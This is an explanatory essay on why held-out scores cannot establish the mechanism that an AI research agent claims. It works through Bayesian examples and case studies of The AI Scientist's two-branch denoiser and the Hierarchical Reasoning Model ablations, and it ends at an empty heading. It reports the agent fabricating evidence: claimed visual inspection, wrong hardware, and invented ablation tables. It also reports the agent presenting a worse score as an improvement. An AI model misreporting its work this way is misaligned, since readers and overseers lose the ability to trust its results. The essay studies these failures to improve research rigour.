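# Why held-out scores cannot confirm an agent's claimed mechanism

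## What a held-out score measures, and what it leaves open

A research agent is an AI system that proposes methods, writes and runs experiments, and reports the results with little human help. Most are large language models with access to a computer, and machine learning suits them because nearly all of the work happens in code. The agent codes a change to how a model learns, trains the model, checks the score, keeps or drops the change, and repeats. When it stops, it writes a paper that gives the method, its score, and usually a claimed mechanism, which is an explanation of why the method works.

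*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) evaluates agents on 100 research tasks. Its instructions require the agent to write down a falsifiable hypothesis before it has results, build the system and run it for real, and then write a report with methods, actual numbers and a discussion. The discussion must name at least one other explanation for the result and say concretely why the agent did or didn't rule it out.

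Scores get much of the attention because a program can compute them without taking up experts' time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that most earlier tests of research agents stick to verifiable results. That study instead gave agents open-ended questions from unpublished conference submissions and had the original authors grade the agents' papers.

A held-out score is a method's performance on data or tasks that played no part in developing it. The separation matters because picking the best of many attempts inflates the winner's score. Suppose an agent tries 100 variants of a classifier, each with a true long-run accuracy of exactly 70%, and compares them on 1,000 examples. Luck typically shifts each measured accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points, and if that luck is independent between variants, the best of the 100 will score around 73.6%. On 1,000 new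 examples, the same variant will score about 70%. Human researchers have this problem too, but an agent can run far more comparisons. It may also find the test answers in a file it can open. Evaluators therefore store the deciding examples where the agent cannot read them, which is called a sequestered test.

### Three claims in one paper

In an invented example, an agent trains a model with an added penalty for changing its answer when the input changes slightly. Accuracy goes up. The agent reports that the penalty made the model smoother, and that smoother models cope better with new inputs. But the agent also retuned the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model) for the version with the penalty but not for the baseline.

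The agent's paper claims that the method works on the data the agent used during development, that it works on fresh tasks, and that smoothness is the reason it works. The development score is some evidence for the first claim, though choosing among many attempts will have inflated it. A sequestered test is good evidence for the second, at least for fresh tasks that resemble those in the test. Neither score is much evidence for the claim about smoothness, because a better learning rate would also have raised accuracy on both sets of data.

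### Why the explanation drops out of the score

An evaluation program runs the method, meaning the code with all its settings, on the test data and counts the correct answers. The score is s = g(m, d), where g is the evaluation program, m is the method and d is the data. The written explanation is not an input to g. If it credited the learning rate instead of smoothness, rerunning the evaluation would give the same score, apart from random variation between runs.

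It doesn't follow that the score has no bearing on explanations at all. An explanation has consequences: if it is true, some scores are more likely than others. So a score can count for one explanation and against another, but only where the two make different scores likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, makes this exact. For a claimed mechanism C, a rival explanation R and a score s:

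P(C | s) / P(R | s) = [P(C) / P(R)] × [P(s | C) / P(s | R)]

The left side is the odds of C against R after the test, and the first bracket on the right is the same odds before it. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the score if C is true divided by its probability if R is true. When both explanations make the score equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. People who disagree about the starting odds can still agree on the ratio. Likelihoodists want to judge evidence by such ratios alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* explains.

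The numbers for the invented case are made up, and only the arithmetic matters. Besides smoothness and the learning rate, the third possible explanation is that the method doesn't work and the agent merely overfitted its development data.

| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance of a good held-out score | Product | Probability after a good score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed mechanism (smoothness) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
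| Rival mechanism (learning rate) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Overfitting | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.74, and dividing each of them by that total gives the last column.

The probability of smoothness has risen from 0.5 to 0.61, but only because the good score nearly ruled out overfitting. The odds of smoothness against the learning rate were 5 to 3 before the test and are still 5 to 3. More tests of the same kind would add little, because even if the probability of overfitting drops to zero, smoothness cannot get above 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. A bad score would not have changed the odds either. If the chance of a bad score is 0.1 under either mechanism and 0.9 under overfitting, smoothness would have fallen to about 0.19 and the learning rate to about 0.12, which is again 5 to 3.

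A reader who never considers the learning rate reaches a very different conclusion. If they assign a probability of 0.8 to smoothness and 0.2 to overfitting, the same good score on the same test raises smoothness to 0.97. This happens because they have given the learning rate's share of the probability to smoothness, the claimed mechanism. It is probably a common way for a held-out score to be mistaken for proof of an explanation, and a good reason to make agents name an alternative.

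Whether a held-out score can confirm a claimed mechanism depends on what "confirm" means. Bayesian philosophers say evidence confirms a hypothesis whenever it raises the hypothesis's probability. By that standard the sequestered score did confirm smoothness, if modestly, and "cannot" is too strong. But someone who asks whether smoothness is the reason usually wants to know whether to believe it over other explanations of the same result. In that sense, the score cannot confirm smoothness against any rival that makes the score just as likely.

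The argument depends on the two 0.9s being equal, and sometimes they won't be. If smoothness implied a gain of five points and the learning rate a gain of one, a measured gain of five would favour smoothness. But only a fairly definite explanation implies a gain of a particular size. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) describes the "weak theories" common in psychology, which predict the direction of an effect but not its size. An explanation of a machine-learning method is weak in the same way if it implies only that the score will go up, and any explanation of a method that really works will imply at least that.

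Machine-learning researchers encountered a similar problem before agents were writing papers. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. They took pipelines from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, and varied choices that ought not to matter, such as the random seed used in training. The resulting models had similar held-out scores but performed differently from one another on stress tests, which probe a model with specially designed inputs. If those inputs had simply been harder, all the models would have got worse by the same amount.

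What a trained model has learned and why a training method works are different questions, so the finding doesn't carry over directly. But the problems are similar, because models with different internal workings can get the same score. D'Amour and colleagues also describe a case, which they class as a separate kind of failure, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had put around lesions they judged cancerous. Held-out photographs from the same source would show the same ink, so we would expect a good score whether the network recognised cancer or ink.

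### Would success be a coincidence otherwise?

Suppose an explanation implies that a method will succeed on fifty fresh tasks, and it does. A serious objection to the argument so far is that this success would be an astonishing coincidence if the explanation were false. Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument for scientific realism, the view that the best scientific theories are at least approximately true. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that on any view except realism, science could only have succeeded by a miracle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* treats this as the most powerful intuition in realism's favour.

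This agrees with an older idea that predicting new facts should count for more than fitting known ones. William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) retells an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin flips, writes them down and adds a guess for the hundredth. Another person writes down all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's prediction for the hundredth flip and give little weight to the first person's. A good held-out score looks a lot like the second person's list.

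Part of this is right, and the table already includes it. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober attribute the difference between predicting data and fitting them to the risk of overfitting. A theorist who fits a theory to known data may also fit the noise, and success on data the theorist didn't use is a sign that this hasn't happened. In the worked example, this is why overfitting falls from 0.2 to 0.03. Giving smoothness extra credit over the learning rate for the same success would count that success twice.

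A physicist derives a prediction from the theory, but the agent's fifty scores come from running a program, which needn't depend on the agent's explanation. Fifty successes would be a miracle if the program were bad, but not if the program is good and the agent is wrong about why.

The history of science has similar successes, even where the theory did produce the prediction. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists a dozen theories that did well in their day but whose central objects, as far as anyone can now judge, don't exist. The list includes phlogiston and the optical ether, the medium in which light waves were thought to travel. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory implied that a bright spot should appear at the centre of the shadow of a circular disc, and this surprising prediction turned out to be correct. *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge* (Vickers, 2020)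 recounts how Arnold Sommerfeld assumed that electrons followed classical elliptical orbits, which physics has since given up, and derived exactly the formula that later followed from Paul Dirac's 1928 theory. Vickers thinks realists can still cope with the case because the old and new theories share enough structure. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025) argues that Paul Drude's false theory of metals explained the Wiedemann-Franz law, which links how well a metal conducts heat to how well it conducts electricity, because two errors cancelled.

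Some entries on Laudan's list are weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* points out that nobody would consider the evidence for humoral medicine or crystalline spheres as strong as the evidence for current theories. It also questions the basis for Laudan's estimate that there were six successful theories that turned out to be wrong for every one that was on the right track. The reply to the objection requires only that a false account can succeed repeatedly for ordinary reasons, so it doesn't depend on that ratio.

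The no-miracles argument depends on how often the explanations in agents' papers are correct, which is unknown. Magnus and Callender, in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, compare the argument to a familiar mistake about medical tests. A test might catch every case of a disease and give a false alarm for one healthy person in ten. If one person in a hundred has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having it. Similarly, if few of the explanations that agents write are correct, most successful methods could come with wrong explanations, even if a method with a wrong explanation seldom succeeds.

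The objection does hold, but only if the explanation itself predicted an unusual pattern of success that its rivals gave no reason to expect. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin builds a similar requirement into his definition of a novel prediction. For example, if the penalty works through smoothness, it should help a lot on noisy inputs and hardly at all on clean ones, whereas a better learning rate should help about equally on both. Suppose the uneven pattern has a probability of 0.8 if smoothness is the reason and 0.2 if the learning rate is. Then finding it multiplies the odds by four, from 5 to 3 up to 20 to 3. The agent should have pre-registered the prediction, meaning recorded it beforehand, because otherwise it could fit the explanation to the pattern afterwards. Finding a pattern that the rival explanations predict differently may be harder than recording the prediction.

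Even then, a successful prediction favours a theory only over rivals that predict something different. Fresnel's bright spot favoured wave theories of light over particle theories because, as John Worrall has argued, it follows from the core idea that light is a wave, but it could not show whether the waves needed an ether. Realists such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos use cases like this to defend realism more generally, arguing that success supports only the parts of a theory that contributed to it. Critics reply that those parts are easy to identify in hindsight, once one knows which survived. Machine learning has an advantage here over nineteenth-century optics, because an engineer can run a targeted ablation, removing the penalty, keeping the new learning rate and training the model again, whereas nobody could remove the ether and repeat the experiment.

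How the agent found the method can also shift the odds. Suppose smoothness was the agent's idea from the start and the first program it wrote on that basis worked. If a correct idea leads to a working method half the time and a wrong one 2% of the time, success on the first try favours the correct idea by 25 to 1. John Maynard Keynes thought the apparent virtue of prediction came from something like this. People who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have independent grounds for it, and he thought those grounds were what supported it. If the agent instead tries 100 methods, all from wrong ideas, it has an 87% chance of at least one success, so having a success to report is hardly any evidence that the idea behind it was correct. The winning method's sequestered score could be the same in both cases, so a reader needs the record of failed attempts to tell them apart.

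### Mistaken and fabricated explanations

So far the agent has made an honest mistake. It ran the experiments it describes and the numbers are real, but it drew the wrong conclusion because it overlooked the learning rate. A fabricated explanation, by contrast, has no support in the work the agent did. The clearest example would be a paper that cites a comparison with and without the penalty when the agent never ran one.

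The held-out score is the same for a fabrication and an honest mistake, but the two are found in different ways. Finding a fabrication requires comparing the paper with the code and the logs of what the agent actually ran, with no new experiment. An honest mistake leaves the logs in order, so finding it takes a further experiment for which the smoothness and learning-rate explanations predict different results. The instructions in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* address both problems by forbidding fabrication and asking for an alternative explanation, but agents may not follow them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* examined its agents' full run logs and found violated instructions and recurring failures.

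A fabricated explanation can still be true, and smoothness may be the reason even if the agent invented the comparison. But once a reader discovers the fabrication, the comparison no longer counts as evidence. A reader who raised the odds from 5:3 to 20:3 because of it has to return to 5:3, and will probably trust the rest of the paper less.

The possibility of fabrication also complicates the case for prediction. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that fitting a hypothesis to known data has an advantage because those data are less likely to have been manipulated or made up than data the hypothesis predicted. This concern applies to an agent that commits to a prediction and then measures the outcome itself, but it is much smaller when someone else runs the test.

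### The same complaint about human papers

This problem predates agents. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that papers often present speculation as explanation and often fail to identify where their gains come from. One of their examples is batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. Its inventors, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, claimed in 2015 that it helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift in the distribution of those signals during training. The technique worked, but Lipton and Steinhardt objected that Ioffe and Szegedy never said how to measure the drift, and that later work suggested the explanation might be wrong. Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to repeat the explanation as a well-known fact.

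Gábor Melis and colleagues examined a series of improvements that researchers had attributed to new network designs, and found that they came from better tuning of the training settings. Once tuned, a plain LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, outperformed the newer designs. The invented agent's gains could likewise come from tuning rather than from its smoothness penalty.

Lipton and Steinhardt also criticize their own work. Steinhardt admits to having written, without an experiment to support it, that high-dimensional data give an attacker more room. A guess that is labeled as one is neither a mistake nor a fabrication, and the two don't object to speculation itself. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, for keeping its thoughts about sexual reproduction in a section marked "Motivation".

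They also give a case for skipping ablations. The breakthrough paper on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, proposed several techniques without testing each one separately, and some later proved unnecessary. But the result was so important, and the experiments so expensive, that it might not have been worth waiting for ablations. For ordinary papers, they suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on their own explanation to make a prediction or to get a system working. An engineer who relied on the smoothness explanation would reuse the penalty in the next model but not the learning rate, and would lose the gain if the rival explanation is right.

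## The AI Scientist's two-branch denoiser

The AI Scientist is a research agent that Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The agent starts from a short working program that its developers supply, runs up to five experiments and writes a paper for about $15. When Sakana AI announced the agent in 2024, the company showcased one of its papers, *DualScale Diffusion*, which the agent wrote using Claude Sonnet 3.5. The company admitted that the paper contained "a slightly unconvincing interpretation of why its method is successful". *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examines *DualScale Diffusion* in detail and concludes that the method improved results but that the agent might be wrong about why.

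### What the agent changed

A diffusion model generates data by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real examples, and a neural network (the denoiser) learns to predict that noise. The denoiser also receives the timestep, a number that indicates how noisy the example is. To generate a new example, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, with 100 steps in this case.

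The agent's diffusion models worked on points on a plane, whereas most work on images. The agent had four datasets of 100,000 points each, which traced a circle, a line, two interleaving crescents ("moons") and a dinosaur. A good model generates new points along the shape it was trained on.

The program that the agent started from had a single denoiser network. The agent put two networks of that size side by side. The "global" branch receives the noisy point as before, while the "local" branch receives it after a learned layer has "upscaled" it from two numbers to four. A small extra network reads the timestep t and produces two weights that add up to 1, and the model mixes the branches accordingly:

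predicted noise = w₁(t) × global(x, t) + w₂(t) × local(upscaled x, t)

The agent claimed that the global branch captures the overall shape, the local branch captures fine detail, and the learned weights shift the balance between them as the noise decreases. It called the weighting the key innovation.

### The scores

The agent measured success by KL divergence, which estimates how far the generated points are from the true distribution. Lower is better.

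| Version | Circle | Dinosaur | Line | Moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original single network | 0.354 | 0.989 | 0.161 | 0.090 |
| Two branches, fixed 50/50 weights | 0.369 | 0.820 | 0.172 | 0.100 |
| Two branches, learned weights | 0.347 | 0.871 | 0.155 | 0.096 |
| "Weight analysis" run | 0.361 | 1.034 | 0.148 | 0.100 |
| Final version, deeper weight network | 0.345 | 0.862 | 0.153 | 0.093 |

Between the original and the final version, the divergence on the dinosaur fell from 0.989 to 0.862, or 12.8%. The circle and the line improved by 2.5% and 5.0%. On the moons the divergence rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the agent reported as a "3.3% improvement". Lu and colleagues checked the main numbers against the experiment logs and found they matched, so the error was only in the agent's description. They also looked at the generated points and thought fewer landed far from the true shape.

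The 12.8% improvement is itself uncertain. The agent described the "weight analysis" run as a study of how the learned weights behave and mentioned no change to the model, so it was apparently a repeat of the run above it. If so, the same model scored 0.871 on the dinosaur one time and 1.034 the next, a gap of 0.163, which is larger than the reported gain of 0.127. On the circle and the moons, the two runs also differ by more than the original and final versions do. The agent wrote that it had fixed the random seed, which should have made repeats come out nearly the same. But *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) prints the program the agent started from, which sets no seed. Two runs are too few to estimate noise well, but the agent had only one run of the original to compare with.

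The experiment had no held-out test set. The program compares the generated points with the same points it used for training, so a model that had memorized them could score well. The agent also saw its scores before it revised the weight network. The case can illustrate a gap between a result and the reason given for it, but without held-out data, results on four small two-dimensional datasets cannot show whether the method generalizes.

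### What makes the local branch local?

According to the agent's paper, the local branch works on all four upscaled numbers, but the code computes four and uses only the first two. Each of those is a weighted sum of the point's original coordinates plus a constant, so the local branch receives the same plane, only stretched, rotated, skewed or shifted. Apart from the upscaling, Lu and colleagues found no obvious reason in the design for the branches to divide into global and local.

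Using all four numbers might not have helped much, because four weighted sums of two coordinates contain no more information than the coordinates themselves. The layer could still make a difference in one way, by learning to magnify the plane. Both branches convert each number they receive into a set of sine and cosine waves, so magnification would make the local branch's waves vary faster across the dinosaur, and the branch could respond to finer detail. The training objective doesn't specifically reward this, and the default starting values in PyTorch, the software the agent used, tend to shrink the plane slightly. Anyone with the trained model could check whether the layer magnifies the plane by looking at four weights.

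Lu and colleagues suggest that the agent had built something closer to a mixture of experts, a design common in large language models in which one network sets how much each of several subnetworks (the experts) contributes. Here the two branches would be the experts, and their contributions would depend on the timestep. This could help because the denoiser's task changes between the early and late steps. When a point is almost all noise, the denoiser can do little more than push it towards the middle of the shape, whereas near the end it has to nudge the point onto the outline. Two experts could divide that work without any upscaling.

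On this account, the agent could still be partly right. Experts that divide the work by noise level might well end up with one handling rough structure and the other handling detail. Lu and colleagues accept that a mixture of experts could learn separate global and local branches, but they say the claim needs more rigorous investigation. If the branches do specialise this way, the agent would be right about the specialisation but wrong that the upscaling causes it. The agent's plot of the weights over time can't settle this. Lu and colleagues took the changing weights as a sign that something non-trivial was happening, but the weights only measure how much the model relies on each branch at each step, and a branch's name in the code doesn't show what it has learned.

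Another possible explanation is that the new model was simply bigger. Based on a count from the code, the original network has about 296,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the two-branch version has about 659,000. Average training time doubled, from 37 to 75 seconds per dataset. Lu and colleagues don't raise this explanation for the denoiser, but they do suspect it for the results in another of the agent's papers, on language modelling. They also warn that the agent often fails to control for parameter count in its experiments, which leads to inaccurate conclusions.

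Some of the agent's supporting evidence was made up. It listed visual inspection among its evaluation methods and reported sharper contours on the dinosaur, but this version of The AI Scientist could not view images. It also named the wrong graphics processor, because it had no way of knowing which one it was running on. The system's builders did look at the images and liked them, so the contours may have been sharper, but the agent's statement is not evidence that they were.

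The AI Scientist's automated reviewer rejected the paper with a score of 5 out of 10. It asked for more ablations and more detail on the upscaling, but also listed the weighting that "dynamically adjusts focus" among the paper's strengths. Lu and colleagues say the reviewer only partly caught the real problems, which take some knowledge of the field to spot.

### Experiments that would decide

A lower divergence on the dinosaur dataset is roughly what we would expect under any of the three explanations, so it is weak evidence for any one over the others. The experiments below could provide stronger evidence. "Gain" means the improvement over the original single network, assuming it is real.

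| Experiment | Agent's explanation (two scales) | Mixture of experts | More parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give both branches the original point and keep the learned weights | Gain mostly disappears | Gain stays | Gain stays |
| Use one branch, widened to the same number of parameters | Gain mostly disappears | Gain mostly disappears | Gain stays |
| Keep both branches but fix the weights at 50/50 | Gain shrinks | Gain shrinks | Gain stays |
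| Repair the upscaling so that the local branch uses all four numbers | Gain grows | Little change | Little change |

The top two rows together would separate all three explanations, though no single row would. If identical branches keep the gain and one wide branch loses it, the mixture of experts is the best explanation of the three. If both keep it, the extra parameters are probably enough, and if both lose it, the agent's explanation looks much better than it does now. The identical branches would need different random starting values so that they could specialise. The single branch would need layers about 408 units wide instead of 256 to be a matched control, a version of equal size that lacks only the part under test.

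The repair is a weaker test of the agent's explanation than it looks. It would add about 65,000 parameters to the local branch, so the comparison version would need the same number of extra parameters. If the repair didn't help, a defender of the explanation could reply that this kind of upscaling was never a good way to give a branch a finer view.

The agent did run the experiment with fixed weights, but none of the proposed explanations fully fits the results. On the dinosaur dataset, fixed weights gave the best score, 0.820, which is 17% below the original network's. So the largest gain in the paper didn't require the agent's claimed key innovation. On the other three datasets, fixed weights did worse than the original network, and the versions with learned weights matched or beat fixed weights in every run. The agent concluded that balancing the branches dynamically was important, which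 is a fair reading of those three datasets. But a mixture of experts would also need its learned weights, so even those results don't support the agent's explanation over the builders'. Extra parameters could account for the gain on the dinosaur dataset but not for the losses on the others. Some of this pattern may be chance, because scores varied so much between runs.

Neither the agent nor Lu and colleagues report the other three experiments. Two years later, Yamada and colleagues repeat the doubt in almost the same words and still call for more rigorous investigation. *DualDiff*, another paper by The AI Scientist, comes closest to a test with identical branches, as it also used two experts on these datasets. But the agent added a training penalty that pushes the experts to differ, so the paper can't show whether they would specialise without one.

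Training the final version on all four datasets took about five minutes, so repeating every version in the table twenty times would take well under a day on one graphics processor. Lu and colleagues attribute the missing controls to the small number of experiments they could allow the agent for each idea. That limit is reasonable for a system that wrote dozens of papers, but a reader interested in this particular explanation could have tested it further for very little money.

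### The 2026 account

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) published an updated description of the system, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, in *Nature* in March. They list incorrect implementations of the main idea, a lack of methodological rigour and many types of hallucination among the agent's common failures. In the supplement to the article's preprint, Yamada and colleagues report that the agent can make critical errors in evaluating results, has trouble telling which of two numbers is larger, and sometimes presents a negative result as an improvement. When an early version of the instructions demanded ablation studies, the agent sometimes invented a whole table of them. New instructions mostly stopped this, although the agent still made up details such as the hardware. The builders advise readers to treat its papers as hints of promising ideas and not to take their scientific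 content at face value.

A newer version of The AI Scientist writes its own starting code, repeats experiments with different random seeds and runs ablations in a separate stage. One of its papers scored well enough to get into a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, though the builders withdrew it as planned. The agent had tested a training penalty meant to help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts, and it reported that the penalty didn't help. When Yamada and colleagues reviewed the paper, they found no clear account of why the penalty should have worked, and about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. They also thought the text could mislead readers into believing that the penalty applied to the network's internal state, when it applied to the input representations. The workshop reviewer who gave the paper its highest score, a 7, described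 the penalty in that mistaken way.

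## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: a hidden test and then ablations

Nobody ran the experiments that could have settled why the AI Scientist's denoiser worked. Researchers did run such experiments on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small puzzle-solving neural network invented by people rather than an agent. Its inventors, at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence and Tsinghua University, credited its success to a brain-inspired design. HRM then did well on hidden puzzles, but when outside researchers swapped out its parts one at a time, they found that most of the success depended on a different part.

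### The puzzles and the model

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar rules. Each task has two or three demonstration pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule changes the first grid into the second, such as by filling in every closed outline. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder tasks.

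Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that their model, HRM, scored 40.3% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, quotes this score as 41%. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. HRM has only 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 tasks, with no earlier training on text.

HRM has a fast module, L, and a slow module, H. Each is a four-layer transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, and each keeps a state, a large array of numbers that it revises as it works. If x is the puzzle, the two updates are:

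z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

One pass of HRM has two cycles. In each cycle, the fast module updates twice and then the slow module updates once. After the second cycle, HRM reads its answer from the slow module's state.

An outer loop repeats the whole pass up to 16 times, and each pass starts from the states the last one left, so HRM can refine its answer. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the network. HRM also learns a signal for when to stop.

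The claimed mechanism involves two modules, which Wang and colleagues describe as a slow, abstract planner (H) and a fast worker that handles details (L). A network that repeats a single computation tends to settle early, and then further steps change almost nothing. They argue that HRM avoids this because each update of H gives L a new context and restarts its computation.

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse brain, where activity in higher areas of the cortex varies in more independent directions than activity in lower areas. After training on Sudoku, HRM's slow module varied in about 90 directions and its fast module in about 30. This ratio of about 3 is fairly close to the 2.25 measured in mice, and an untrained copy of HRM showed no such difference. They call this "a potential mechanistic explanation" of HRM's success, but they say the evidence is correlational and leave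 open whether HRM needs the hierarchy.

As evidence that the design raised the score, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* compared HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which scored 21%. The paper said that switching to the hierarchical framework and adding the learned stopping signal more than doubled this. But the transformer answered in a single pass, while HRM had both the two modules and the outer loop, so either could have produced the gain. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) complained in *Less is More* that without an ablation table it was hard to tell which parts of HRM were helping, and why.

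### The hidden test

ARC Prize keeps a set of tasks off the internet to check scores like this one. In August 2025, it published HRM's results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model. It also scored 2% on 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which ARC Prize didn't consider meaningful progress.

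The test was unusual because HRM can't attempt a task it hasn't trained on. For each new grid, it receives the grid and a puzzle ID that labels the task, but not the demonstration pairs, so it must learn during training which rule goes with each label. ARC Prize therefore trained HRM on the hidden tasks' demonstration pairs and withheld only the answers to the new grids. So the 32% is a score for the whole training procedure, including the modules, the outer loop and the data preparation.

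ARC Prize considered the drop from 41% to 32% on the high side of normal. It hasn't matched the public and hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks for difficulty, and luck matters too, since a score of 32% on 100 tasks has a standard error of nearly 5 points. If HRM had overfitted the public tasks, ARC Prize would have expected about 10% or less.

The hidden test is therefore good evidence that HRM's ability wasn't limited to the public tasks, but not that the hierarchy was responsible, because HRM had both its modules and its outer loop during the test.

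### Swapping out the hierarchy

In a targeted ablation, the researcher replaces the part said to explain the score with a matched control and leaves everything else unchanged. The researcher then trains both versions from scratch, preferably several times with different random seeds, and compares the difference in scores with what each explanation implies. A research agent could do all of this in code, though choosing the right control takes judgement.

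Replacing a part is usually better than deleting it. Deleting HRM's slow module would remove about half of the parameters, and a lower score might then mean only that the model had become too small.

Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI lab Ndea, led the ablations for ARC Prize. The first replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters and kept the rest of the procedure, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. Another kept the two modules and varied the number of passes through the outer loop. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score.

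Jolicoeur-Martineau quotes exact scores for three of the four combinations. ARC Prize says only that the fourth, a transformer with one pass, was on par with HRM.

| | One pass | Many passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | about 19% | 35.7% |
| HRM's two modules | 19% | 39.0% |

Wang and colleagues had in effect compared the top left cell with the bottom right. The transformer with many passes did well and the two modules with one pass did badly, the opposite of what we would expect if the hierarchy explained most of the difference. The outer loop adds about 17 points to the transformer and 20 to HRM, while the two modules add roughly nothing with one pass and about 3 points with many.

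Suppose a gap of 5 points or less had a 5% chance if the hierarchy accounted for most of the model's score and an 80% chance if the outer loop did. With these invented numbers, the first ablation alone multiplies the odds in favour of the outer loop by 16.

The outer loop seems to help mainly during training. ARC Prize trained one model with up to 16 passes and then allowed it only one pass at test time. That model still beat one trained with a single pass by more than 15 points. Using the learned stopping signal instead of always running 16 passes changed the score by only a few points.

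Two further ablations concerned the data. Wang and colleagues had trained HRM on 960 tasks, including the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks. In one ablation, ARC Prize trained it on those 400 alone, and it scored 31%, a loss of 10 points. ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance comes from fitting the particular tasks in the evaluation, and that little carries over from other tasks. But this ablation also removed more than half of the training tasks, so part of the loss may come from simply having less data. The 400 tasks could also still help one another, so 31% may overstate what HRM can learn from a single task.

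HRM also trains on altered copies of each task, with the grids rotated, flipped or recoloured. At test time it answers many altered copies of the new grid and takes a majority vote. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 copies, but ARC Prize found that 300 did nearly as well and that even 30 came within 4% of the best performance.

### How far to trust the ablations

ARC Prize's transformer matched HRM in parameter count, but ARC Prize didn't tune the transformer's settings, and HRM did more computation. One pass through HRM runs 24 layers (six updates of four layers each), whereas a transformer of that size runs eight layers once each. Both differences probably helped HRM, so the hierarchy's own contribution may be smaller than the measured gap.

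ARC Prize doesn't report how much the scores vary between seeds. HRM scored 40.3% in the original paper and 39.0% in the ablations, so some of a 3-point gap could easily be noise. The outer loop's 20-point effect is too large to dismiss as noise.

A transformer could match HRM in both parameters and computation if it ran three times per pass. It would then have an inner loop too, and the main remaining difference would be HRM's division into slow and fast modules. This is arguably the fairest control for the claim about hierarchy, but ARC Prize didn't run it.

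Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, avoided the problem by using a control that needed less computation than the original. They removed the slow module and expanded the fast one from four layers to eight, which kept the model about the same size. On Sudoku, this flat version did as well as the original or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Extra computation therefore can't explain its performance.

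#### Parts that compensate for each other

Even a perfectly matched ablation shows only whether a method needs a part, not whether the original method used it. When researchers retrain a network without some part, the remaining parts can learn to do its job. HRM's modules may have divided the work between planning and details, and the transformer that replaced them may have learned some division of its own. This matters for the claim about how HRM works internally, but much less for the claim that the hierarchy produced the 41% score, because an ordinary transformer achieved most of that score.

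A large drop can also mislead, because a part may matter for a reason other than the claimed one. Jolicoeur-Martineau built the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network but keeps both states. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters. On hard Sudoku puzzles, its accuracy was 87.4% with two states, 71.9% with one and 77.6% with seven. The drop with one state could suggest a hierarchy, but Jolicoeur-Martineau explains the results more simply. One state holds the current answer and the other holds the reasoning so far, and neither needs to be "higher".

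Even two states may be unnecessary. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) describes a later model by Liao and Poggio that matches TRM on Sudoku with one state. It does this by feeding the state from the start of each pass back in at every inner step, and it does much worse without that connection. According to Ge and Liao, the second state was useful because it carried older information forward.

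#### Interactions

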